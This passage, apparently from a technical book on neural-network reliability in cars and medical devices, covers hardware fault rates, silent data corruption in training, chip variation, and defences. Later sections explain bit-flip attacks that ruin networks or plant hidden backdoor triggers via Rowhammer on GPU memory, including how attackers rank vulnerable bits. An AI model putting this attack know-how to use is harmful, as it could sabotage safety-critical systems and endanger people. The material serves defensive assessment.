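The 8-bit driving network has about 249 million bits. At 20 FIT per million bits, a figure that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues take from a chipmaker's data, its memory would have a fault rate of about 5,000 FIT, or five flips per million hours. (The paper gives five flips per hour, which is a million times too high, so its estimate of 8.3 days for 1,000 flips should be about 23,000 years.) If the memory has no error correction and the network is allowed the whole 10 FIT of level D, at most 0.2% of flips may do harm. About 1,500 injections without a harmful result would support that.

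However, the same paper quotes a flip probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ per bit per nanosecond for static memory, or roughly 4,800 FIT per million bits. At that rate, only about eight flips in a million can be allowed to cause harm, and the number of clean injections needed rises to about 360,000. Uncertainty in the flip rate can therefore matter more than how carefully the injections are done.

### Putting real chips in a particle beam

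Engineers measure the flip rate by placing a working chip in a beam of neutrons with energies similar to those of cosmic-ray neutrons near the ground. The beam is so intense that in an hour the chip can receive as many neutrons as it would in tens of thousands of years on the road. Dividing the number of wrong outputs by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the chip's cross-section, which is its effective target area. For example, a chip that produces 100 wrong outputs after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre has a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ cm². At sea level about 13 such neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, so the chip's error rate in use is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 13 FIT. With only 100 wrong outputs, the statistical uncertainty is about ±20%.

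Fernando dos Santos and colleagues applied the method to object detection in 2017. They ran the YOLO detector on three generations of GPUs in neutron beams and compared each output with that of a fault-free run. They also separated tolerable errors from critical ones. A car will still brake if the box around an obstacle shifts by a few pixels, but it may not if the box disappears.

A beam strikes everything on the chip, including the control circuits that software injection cannot reach, and the test requires no assumptions about what the faults look like. But it rarely shows which circuit was hit, so a designer cannot tell what to protect. Some groups therefore combine beams with software injection, as in a study of GPUs and reprogrammable chips that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite. Beam tests also don't measure defects from manufacture or wear, which operators' records suggest cause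 most of the silent corruption in data centres.

### What data-centre records show

Companies that train language models run tens of thousands of GPUs for months, so they can observe rare faults directly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier reports of silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

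In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical problems or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The paper gives an overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which implies that the job ran for about 73 days, assuming eight GPUs per server.

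| Record | Exposure (GPU-hours) | Events | Rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, cited by Ma and colleagues | 21 million | 6 interruptions | 290 FIT |
| Lei and colleagues | 35 million | 18 incidents | 510 FIT |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | about 56 million | 37 interruptions | 660 FIT |

The rates are close, given how differently the operators counted, and they are 29 to 66 times the limit for level D. Only three of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused a visible training failure, and the operator would probably have missed most of the others without the added checks. Meta's six incidents all interrupted training, so the true number of corruptions in that run may have been several times higher. The rates do not carry over directly to a car, because its chip is smaller and works under different conditions, and a corrupted calculation does not necessarily cause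 the system to miss a pedestrian.

Faults are also concentrated in a few machines, which the averages don't show. The 37 interruptions came from seven servers. At ByteDance, every detected fault recurred on the same GPU, at intervals from seconds to days, which suggests defective hardware rather than stray particles. Nearly all GPUs have a rate far below the average of 510 FIT, and a few have rates thousands of times higher. Injecting one random bit flip into a healthy chip is therefore a poor model of these faults.

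Standard tests often miss faulty hardware. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines known to be faulty, and the diagnostics caught two. All eight had passed screening before they entered service, so their faults were the hardest for such tests to detect. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and report that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Some faults appear only in one type of calculation or one range of values. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs produced errors every time and others once in 100 million runs. Error-correcting memory gave no warning because its error counts were unrelated to the corruption, and in one case that Lei and colleagues describe, it missed a flipped memory bit.

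Measuring a fault can also make errors less frequent. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, apparently because the extra work changed the timing. Ma and colleagues found that one machine rarely erred when they checked every part of the calculation but produced errors at every step when they checked only once per step. A low error rate measured under close observation may therefore underestimate the rate in normal use.

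### When the corruption happens during training

A hardware fault during training can alter the weights in every copy of the finished network. Ma and colleagues studied this using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that makes healthy machines produce bit-identical results, so any difference was due to the hardware.

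The worst machine got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while three machines showed no errors in that experiment. Individual values were sometimes wrong by factors in the hundreds or far more. Yet the gradient, the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights, was never off by more than 5.1% of its size in any step. During longer runs, the weights drifted away from those of the healthy machine, but the training loss looked the same.

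Drift alone seems to do little damage. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. The exception was a model whose loss jumped shortly before the end of training on one task, where its accuracy was zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. On other machines a similar jump came earlier, and training recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study that also used faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is to begin with.

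Injecting faults lets researchers choose where an error occurs, which they can't do with real faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of small language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. The effects of faults in the forward pass, which computes the output, mostly faded. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did far more harm because they go directly into the weights. More frequent faults also did more harm. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with faults in one step in 100, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

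Their remedy is to watch for a sudden jump in the size of the weight changes and, when one occurs, to recompute the last step. Over 10,000 steps, faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50, with similar results for the two larger models. The check slowed training by about 1%. However, the experimenters switched the fault off during the recomputation. A defective GPU could repeat the fault, although many real faults are erratic enough that a second attempt will usually succeed.

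In August 2026, Xia and colleagues tested the same remedy for comparison with their own and got a weaker result. With ten corrupted values per fault, it removed only about 40% of the lasting damage and slowed training by 11% to 12%. One reason may be that some harmful faults cause no jump. They found that faults in a transformer's "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Most other faults in the forward pass caused a large disturbance that faded.

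TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results, and it monitors the rest of the forward pass for values of abnormal size. In the backward pass, it relies on the exponent rule. Gradients are tiny numbers with many 0s in their exponents, so a flip tends to enlarge them. TrainSDC multiplies them all by 2¹⁵ during the calculation, which turns more of those 0s into 1s, so that a flip tends to shrink the number instead. It then divides them by the same factor before the update. In tests on two models with 0.6 and about 1 billion parameters, the method slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%, and the final loss was almost the same as without faults. But the method assumes that faults are brief and do not recur in the same way. A permanent defect could give the same wrong answer both times, and the defects Lei and colleagues found in the field were permanent.

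For the pedestrian detector, corruption during training is an easier problem than a bit flip in the car, because the developer tests the network after training it, whereas the bit flip happens after all testing is over. A model with zero accuracy will fail any test, and the developer can judge one whose weights have only drifted like any other trained network.

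## Allowing for differences between chips, ageing and low voltage

A developer can test a trained network thoroughly and still know little about the chip that runs it in a particular car. Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues write in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI* that process variation makes speed and power leakage differ within one chip, between chips from the same wafer, and between wafers. Chips also change with age, so the same weights may give different answers in two cars, or in the same car ten years apart.

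### How a small difference becomes a wrong answer

A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. At 658 MHz, each step lasts 1.52 nanoseconds. Suppose a multiplication and addition take 1.35 nanoseconds in a typical circuit. A circuit that is 15% slower needs 1.55 nanoseconds, so the chip stores the result before it is complete. Carries travel from the low bits of a sum to the high bits, so the high bits usually settle last, and a result stored too early tends to be badly wrong.

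Memory cells become unreliable when a chip lowers its supply voltage to save energy. Power use falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 16% saves about 30% of the power. But some cells have slightly mismatched transistors and cannot hold or return their bit at the lower voltage. According to Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, the share of failing cells rises exponentially below the lowest error-free voltage. A cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at every lower one, and the weak cells differ from chip to chip. Error-correcting memory usually repairs only one error per word, which is not enough at these error rates. If 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors.

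A defective multiplier, such as one with an internal wire stuck at 0 or 1, gives the same wrong product every time it receives the same inputs.

All these limits shift after the chip has passed its tests. Years of use trap charge in the transistors' insulating layers, which makes them switch more slowly. Heat usually slows them further, although at low voltages cold can be worse. The typical circuit above has 0.17 nanoseconds to spare when new. If ageing slows it by 10% and a hot day by another 5%, it needs 1.56 nanoseconds and misses the deadline. Memory cells that store a network's fixed weights can hold the same bit for years, which makes them age unevenly. Shafique's group therefore designed DNN-Life, a circuit that changes how the chip writes the weights so that each cell spends about as much time at 0 as at 1.

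### Four bad units among 65,536

Many neural-network chips multiply in a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that communicate only with their neighbours. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. Activations then move across the rows, one unit per clock step. Each unit multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the product to the running total from the unit above, and passes the new total down. The bottom unit in each column outputs the finished sum for one neuron.

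Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, simulated a 256 × 256 array down to its logic gates and fixed some internal wires at 0 or 1. Four faulty units cut accuracy on TIMIT, a speech recognition test, from 74.13% to 39.69%. The errors were large because the faults often hit the high bits of a result. Each faulty unit also handles about 61 weights in every 2,000 × 2,000 layer of the speech network, for every input, because the chip must load these layers in pieces. The simulation left out faults in the memory and control circuits.

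### Repairing each chip separately

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with a fault map, a list of the broken units that factory tests find on each chip. The array loads weights in a fixed order, so the map also shows which weights are affected. The pattern repeats every 256 places, so a broken unit in row 3, column 5 spoils every weight that connects inputs 3, 259, 515 and so on to neurons 5, 261, 517 and so on.

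Fault-aware pruning sets all these weights to zero. A broken unit may still give a wrong output when loaded with a zero, so the designers add a bypass around each unit, which enlarges the array by about 9%. Retraining then adjusts the other weights to compensate.

With pruning alone, the speech network and a digit classifier lost almost no accuracy, even with a quarter of the units faulty. AlexNet, an image classifier, did much worse because one faulty unit removes a whole channel of a filter. After retraining, AlexNet lost only 8% in accuracy with half the units faulty. Retraining took up to an hour per chip, or 12 minutes with slightly lower accuracy.

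Retraining for a million faulty chips at 12 minutes each would take 200,000 hours, or 83 days on 100 machines, which a carmaker could manage. Producing the evidence would be harder, because retraining gives each faulty chip its own network. The developer would have to repeat the 30,000 staged emergencies for each one or argue convincingly that all the retrained networks behave alike. Liu and colleagues add that retraining is too slow for faults that appear in use and needs training data that may no longer be available. Zhang and colleagues left faults from ageing to future work.

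Fault-aware mapping avoids retraining. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so software can rearrange them to put the least important weights on the broken units. SalvageDNN, another method from Shafique's group, maps weights in this way. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) keeps using the faulty unit and builds its known behaviour into the calculation, without changing the hardware.

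Liu and colleagues also describe spare units that redo the calculations assigned to broken units anywhere in the grid. The spares take up chip area and can cover only a limited number of faults. Within that limit, the car runs exactly the network that the developer tested, so this remedy is the easiest to defend in a safety case.

### Training once for every chip

Stutz and colleagues train a single network to tolerate random bit errors, so nobody has to map the errors on each chip. At each training step, they run the network once with intact weights and once after flipping each stored bit with probability p, then use both results to adjust the weights. They also clip the weights to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1.

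They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their network has 5.5 million weights, so at 8 bits per weight an error rate of 1% flips about 440,000 bits. The table gives average accuracy over 50 random error patterns. The networks in the last two rows were trained at p = 1%.

| Network | No errors | 0.5% of bits wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, robust number format only | 95.68% | 88.72% | 67.95% | 31.35% |
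| 8-bit, with clipping | 95.18% | 93.05% | 91.07% | 87.78% |
| 8-bit, clipping and bit-error training | 95.10% | 93.64% | 92.59% | 91.35% |
| 4-bit, clipping and bit-error training | 94.61% | 92.96% | 91.66% | 90.23% |

At an error rate of 1%, the memory uses about 30% less energy. Stutz and colleagues report savings of 20% for less than one point of accuracy, and 30% for less than 2.5 points with 4-bit weights, both compared with a normally trained 8-bit network. The extended version, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, reports that clipping each layer separately lowers these losses to 0.8 and 2 points, and that similar training limits the harm from bit errors in activations and inputs.

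Most of the gain comes from clipping, which keeps the weights small. Training still pushes the network towards confident answers, and with small weights it can produce them only by combining many weights, so damage to a few matters less. The smaller size alone does not help, because the errors shrink in proportion. In a network with slightly looser clipping, training for less confident answers reduced accuracy at a 1% error rate from 86.9% to 70.6%.

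A detail of the number format can matter just as much. With 0.05% of its bits wrong, a 4-bit network was 9.6% accurate when the software cut off fractions and 94.3% accurate when it rounded them. Without bit errors, the two versions differed by half a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them.

Training on one chip's error pattern works only for that chip. A network trained on a fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong was 92.6% accurate on that pattern but 38.4% accurate on random patterns with the same bit error rate. Another network, trained without clipping, had its test error rise from 7.9% to 14.1% when the bit error rate on its own pattern fell from 2.5% to 1%, as it would if the voltage rose. This happened even though the network had trained with every remaining bit error. Ageing also changes the pattern, so a network tuned to a new chip may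 not suit the same chip years later.

Random training carried over better to error patterns measured on two real chips. On the first, accuracy was 90.6% with about 2.75% of bits wrong. On the second, accuracy was about the same, 91.0%, even though only 1.08% of bits were wrong, because that chip's errors line up in columns and can hit the top bit of many weights at once. The average bit-error rate is therefore not enough to predict a network's accuracy on a given chip.

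For the pedestrian detector, saving 30% of the memory's energy does not justify three more mistakes per hundred images. It makes more sense to run the car's memory at a voltage where new chips make no errors, and to keep the training as a reserve for cells that weaken later.

### Analog chips, where variation changes the weights

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a device. The chip applies the activations as voltages, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. This saves the energy of moving weights, but any variation in a device changes the weight it stores.

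Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, distinguish programming noise from later changes. Programming noise is the error left after the chip has set a device as closely as it can. Read noise makes the value fluctuate from one use to the next. Drift lowers the conductance over time, notably in phase-change memory, which stores values in a material that switches between crystalline and disordered states. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports a device that suppresses such fluctuations.

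How much variation a network tolerates depends on its task. In simulations with *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a small classifier on CIFAR-10 kept reasonable accuracy until device variation reached 20%, while a larger one on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet lost significant accuracy at 5%. Stuck devices did more harm than variation or drift.

Noise-aware training randomly changes the weights during training, much as Stutz and colleagues flip bits. Büchel and colleagues applied it, with weight clipping, to the language model Phi-3-mini and simulated the noise of a real phase-change chip. Noise cut the original model's average score on nine benchmarks from 70.03% to 62.02%, and the retrained model scored 66.22% with the same noise. Here too, clipping helped more than the added noise. Training took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs, but it only has to be done once for all chips. The retrained model also withstood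 drift and read noise better on the two benchmarks used to test them.

Adding small sets of weights to the model is a less demanding remedy. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), these added weights raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a reasoning task with analog noise from 37.98% to 70.74%, which was still about 15 points below the digital version's score.

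Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, also train the noisy network to copy a noise-free version's attention, meaning which parts of the input it draws on. In simulations of a small image classifier at the strongest noise level, accuracy was 2.09% without special training, 58.86% with ordinary noise-aware training and 66.05% with attention copying added. But they tested each network at the noise level it was trained on, and a drifting chip's noise level will change.

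### Judging the worst chips in the population

Nearly all these results are averages over simulated chips, and an average can hide the chips that matter most. In a made-up example, every chip of design A recognises 99.0% of pedestrian images. In design B, 99 chips in 100 recognise 99.5% and the other recognises 49.5%, so the average is also 99.0%.

Software that tracks people across frames can bridge an occasional miss, but it cannot rescue a detector that misses half of them. Suppose the car therefore fails in one emergency in 10,000 with a 99.0% chip, one in 20,000 with a 99.5% chip, and one in ten with the bad chip. Design A just meets the earlier limit of one miss in 10,000 emergencies. Design B's failure rate is

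0.99 × 1/20,000 + 0.01 × 1/10 ≈ 1/950

which is more than ten times the limit, and one car in a hundred causes nearly all the failures. Yet a trial of 50 chips has a 60% chance of including no bad one, and design B then looks like the better product. It would in fact be better if the maker found and discarded the bad chips.

Random sampling can miss rare bad chips even when the sample is large. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi simulated an analog chip running a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.14% accuracy, and limited the error in each weight to 0.03. The worst of 100,000 random chips scored 88.77%. When the researchers searched for the most harmful combination of errors within the same limit, accuracy fell to 0%. Training against such combinations raised the worst case only to about 35%.

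A factory is very unlikely to produce that combination by chance. By the rule of three, the 100,000 draws imply that at most about 30 chips in a million score below 88.77%, if real devices vary as independently as the simulated ones. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who include Yan, Hu and Shi, accept that such extremes may be exceedingly rare. They propose judging a design by the accuracy that all but the worst k% of chips reach, and suggest k = 1.

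This measure reveals more than an average does. On a test of school mathematics problems, the original Phi-3-mini scored 58.5 ± 8.1% over ten simulated programmings of the analog chip, and the retrained model scored 71.4 ± 1.0%. If those spreads are standard deviations of a bell curve, all but the worst 1% of chips would score at least about 40% with the original model and 69% with the retrained one. Retraining would then raise this minimum by 29 points but the average by only 13. Ten programmings are too few to confirm that the scores follow a bell curve.

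For a car, k = 1 is too lenient. Design B would pass with 99.5%, because its bad chips are the 1% that the measure excludes. To meet the limit, design B could have at most one bad chip in 2,000, and showing this by sampling would require testing 6,000 chips without finding a bad one. Yan and colleagues suggest testing every chip instead. Running 10,000 labelled images at 30 per second takes less than six minutes and would easily expose a chip that misses half the pedestrians.

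A factory test is a poor guide to how the chip will behave after years of heat and wear. The car should therefore repeat a shorter version of the test throughout its life, using stored images with known answers, both at a cold start and when the chip is hot.

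## Assessing faults that an attacker chooses

Fault injection, beam tests and factory tests estimate how often a random fault does harm, but that estimate is of little use once an attacker can choose the fault. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared the two cases on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights occupy 93.5 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 percentage points, while flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes.

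Random injection tests would correctly show that this network tolerates random faults well, but they would almost certainly miss those 13 bits, because there are about 7 × 10⁹³ ways to pick 13 bits from 93.5 million. Many other sets may be just as harmful, though the result with 100 random flips suggests that they are a tiny share of the total. Stray particles are no more likely to hit a harmful set. At five flips per million hours, the lower of the two rates worked out for the driving network, 13 flips of any kind would take 2.6 million hours.

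### Finding the bits that matter

A bit-flip attack resembles an adversarial example, except that the attacker changes the weights instead of the input and limits the number of changed bits instead of the size of δ. If B is the string of stored bits, B′ the altered string and L the loss on some sample images, the attacker looks for

max L(B′), over all B′ that differ from B in at most N bits.

An attacker cannot try every set of bits, so they estimate how much changing each bit would raise the loss. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, gives this estimate for all the bits at once. The attacker ranks the bits by this estimate, changes the one that raises the loss most, and repeats. For this attack, Rakin and colleagues needed the network's weights and 256 sample images, but no training data or correct labels.

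They flipped the bits in software, and the table gives the median number of flips over five runs that brought accuracy below 0.2%.

| Network (8-bit weights) | Bits holding the weights | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

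A larger network is evidently no safer. Lower-precision weights did not help either, as most networks with 4-, 6- or 8-bit weights failed within 20 bit flips on CIFAR-10. Rakin and colleagues also tried the equivalent of adversarial training, attacking one bit per batch of images, but it did not make the network more robust. They argue that a network has so many bits that some vulnerable ones will always remain. Training against random bit errors worked well for low-voltage chips, but it therefore cannot be assumed to work against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

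Networks with 32-bit floating-point weights are much easier to ruin. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In nearly every network, 40% to 50% of the parameters were vulnerable. They tested every bit in the smallest networks, but in the largest they sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the top exponent bit of each, because a complete test of one of these networks would have taken 942 days.

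The share of vulnerable parameters is close to half because ReLU tends to block the damage from a flipped top exponent bit when the weight is negative but not when it is positive. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable.

These are shares of parameters, and the share of harmful bits is smaller. If 47% of the weights have one damaging bit among their 32, a random flip does this much harm about 1.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker who neither knew the network nor controlled where the flips landed, and found that this rate was still high enough for the attack to succeed. Capping activations at 6 reduced the vulnerable share of parameters in one network from 47% to 3%, and using low-precision weights in a digit classifier reduced it from 50% to between 1% and 2%. So 8-bit weights stop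 an attacker who flips bits blindly, but the 13 flips in ResNet-18 show that they don't stop one who has the weights and ranks the bits.

### Flips that plant a backdoor

A drop to 0.1% accuracy is easy to notice, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can instead use bit flips to plant a backdoor, with no access to the training data. *TBT* (2019) introduced the idea for networks already in use. Tol, Islam and colleagues carried it out on real hardware in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). They found that earlier software simulations were often unrealistic, because real memory restricts which bits an attacker can change.

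The main obstacle was the number of flips required. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks needed tens or even hundreds, while its attack needs one in a network with full-precision weights. Averaged over the paper's experiments, which included traffic signs, the backdoor worked on 99.6% of inputs that contained the trigger and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.06%. The slides for the paper illustrate this with speed-limit signs that the network reads as stop signs once they carry the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a one-flip backdoor for quantised networks, whose weights are low-precision integers.

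On 10,000 test images, a 0.06 percentage point loss in accuracy is six extra mistakes. A car that checks for ageing by testing itself on stored images would probably miss such a backdoor if it counted only right and wrong answers. Comparing the network's exact scores with stored ones would give it a better chance of detecting the backdoor.

These attacks are also less dependable on real memory than the averages suggest. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that an attack on memory flips other bits besides the intended ones. These extra flips, which differ from one memory device to the next, weaken the backdoor and lower normal accuracy. To get round this, they first measure which bits flip in the target's memory, then design the backdoor to allow for all of them. The attacker still has to fit the attack to each device, which makes it hard to repeat across a million cars.

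### Rowhammer on a graphics card

Most of these studies assume that the attacker flips bits with Rowhammer. Main memory holds each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes each row every few hundredths of a second. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program opens one row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so ordinary access permissions do not prevent the flip.

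Denser memory is easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) collects figures showing that the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 computer memory to about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. The number was 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and also found in cars.

*GPUHammer* was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, the kind of hardware on which most large networks run. The researchers attacked four of the many memory banks on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and obtained eight bit flips. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five well-known image networks from as much as 80% to below 1%. The networks were this vulnerable because they stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which flipping the top exponent bit can multiply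 a weight by 65,536.

The demonstration assumed that error correction was off and that the attacker's program shared the card's memory with the victim's. All eight flips were single-bit errors, which error-correcting memory repairs, so in July 2025 Nvidia advised customers to switch error correction on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the products concerned, including Jetson, a line of small computers for robots and other devices. On the A6000, error correction uses 6.25% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it slows networks by up to 10%.

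### How the flips outran error correction

The advice held for about a year. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger attack on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction off, the A6000 produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 study, and the A5000 produced about 378,000.

Error correction on these cards appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, enough to repair one flip in each 16-byte word and detect two. Its strength depends on flips being rare. Suppose that flips land at random, with an average of λ per word. Among n words, the expected numbers with exactly two and exactly three flips are then roughly

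nλ²/2 and nλ³/6

when λ is small. The four memory banks tested on the A5000 hold about 16.8 million words and suffered about 94,000 flips, so λ is about 0.0056. The formulas predict 265 double flips and half a triple flip. The researchers counted 306 and 2. At the 2025 rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the same calculation gives one double flip in about half a million gigabytes. Error correction was therefore a sound answer to the first attack, and it failed because double flips increase with the square of the flip rate and triple flips with the cube.

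The researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across all four cards. They could switch error correction on only in their own A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three did not offer the option. Press coverage, such as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), nevertheless describes the attack as defeating active error correction on all four.

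On that A6000, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one disables the card until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud service. In a safety-critical system, error correction may therefore replace a wrong answer with no answer, which helps only if something else can take over. The card keeps computing for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error, so it may still output a bad result. Lin and colleagues recorded 94 detected errors, and one triple flip that the memory "corrected" to a wrong value without reporting an error. They also showed that the flips could give an attacker control of the whole computer, and an attacker with that control can replace the network.

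Corrected errors are far more common than uncorrectable ones, so a sudden rise in their number is a useful warning, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026. According to a bulletin from OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, Nvidia now advises users to keep error correction on but not to treat it as complete protection. Nvidia also recommends isolating the card from the host computer's memory, reviewing who shares it, and using data-centre products where more assurance is needed.

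### What is known about other cards

The evidence on data-centre cards is reassuring but limited. In 2025 the Toronto group found no bit flips on an A100, which uses stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. In 2026 the group's stronger attack produced none on an A30, which uses an older version of HBM, or on the A10, L4 and L40. Each of these tests covered one gigabyte of memory.

If a test of one gigabyte finds no flips, the rule of three puts the rate below about three per gigabyte, but only for the attack tested. A better attack raised the rate on the A6000 roughly 7,000-fold in a year. High-bandwidth memory is also vulnerable in principle. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips, connected to special test equipment instead of a GPU, had bit flips after about 20,000 accesses. The *GPUThor* paper suggests that cards without flips may have better built-in defences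 that require a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all.

Newer memory, such as the HBM3 in Nvidia's H100, corrects errors inside the memory chip as well. Lin and colleagues expect this to hide single flips but warn that attacks flipping several bits at once may get past it. The A100 and later server cards still rely on the kind of error-correcting code that triple flips defeated on the A6000. If somebody learns to produce triple flips on these cards, some will go undetected, but the Toronto group has not yet produced even a single flip on them.

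### Which installations are exposed

The GPU attacks work only if the attacker can run a program on the card that runs the network and the card's memory is susceptible. To choose the most damaging bits, the attacker also needs the network's weights. If every car of a given model carries the same network, the attacker only has to copy it from one car. Many developers also build on a public network, and Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker can target the layers that the developer's network shares with the public one.

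Most vehicles and medical devices fail the first condition. A car's onboard computer runs the carmaker's software and does not run programs for outsiders, and a network built into a scanner is in much the same position. Cars rely on this isolation for protection, because their LPDDR4 memory needs fewer accesses to flip a bit than ordinary computer memory does. Attacks that use voltage glitches or electromagnetic interference do not require running a program on the machine, but they generally require someone to be at or near it, so they endanger only one car at a time.

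A hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service could meet the conditions without knowing it. Some providers divide a GPU's time among several customers, and the hospital should ask whether its provider does. So could a hospital whose workstation reads scans in the morning and runs other departments' programs in the afternoon. The Next Web adds that an unshared GPU is also exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded model or a software package that a training script fetches. A car would come closer to meeting the conditions if passengers could install apps that ran on the same chip and memory as the pedestrian detector. Running the apps on separate hardware would remove that route.

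Rowhammer matters most when an attacker can run a program but has no permission to change the weights. Someone who can send cars a false software update doesn't need Rowhammer, because the update can contain a different network. But if a carmaker secures its updates and still lets unvetted apps run alongside the detector, one of those apps could use Rowhammer to change the weights, and permissions alone won't prevent it.

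An assessor cannot add a rate for these attacks to the 10 FIT for random faults, because there is no record from which to estimate how many will occur per hour. The assessor can, however, ask the supplier which parties may run programs on the detector's hardware, who can change that list, and which attacks the supplier has tried on that exact type of memory. If outsiders can run code there and the memory is known to be prone to bit flips, it is prudent to assume that a determined attacker will find a bit that does harm when flipped, however rarely random flips do damage.

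## Testing with noisy, degraded and adversarial inputs

A detector whose chip and weights are intact can still fail because of the images it receives. What a test result means depends on which disturbances the tester chose. Blur, fog and compression represent the poor images that every car eventually encounters. A camera that is broken or blinded by bright light loses part or all of the image. An adversarial change is calculated by an attacker for a particular network and would almost never occur by chance.

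### Scoring natural corruption

ImageNet-C is the usual test for natural corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and JPEG compression.

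Raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions, because fog usually hides more than a change in brightness does. The corruption error therefore uses AlexNet as a yardstick. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then

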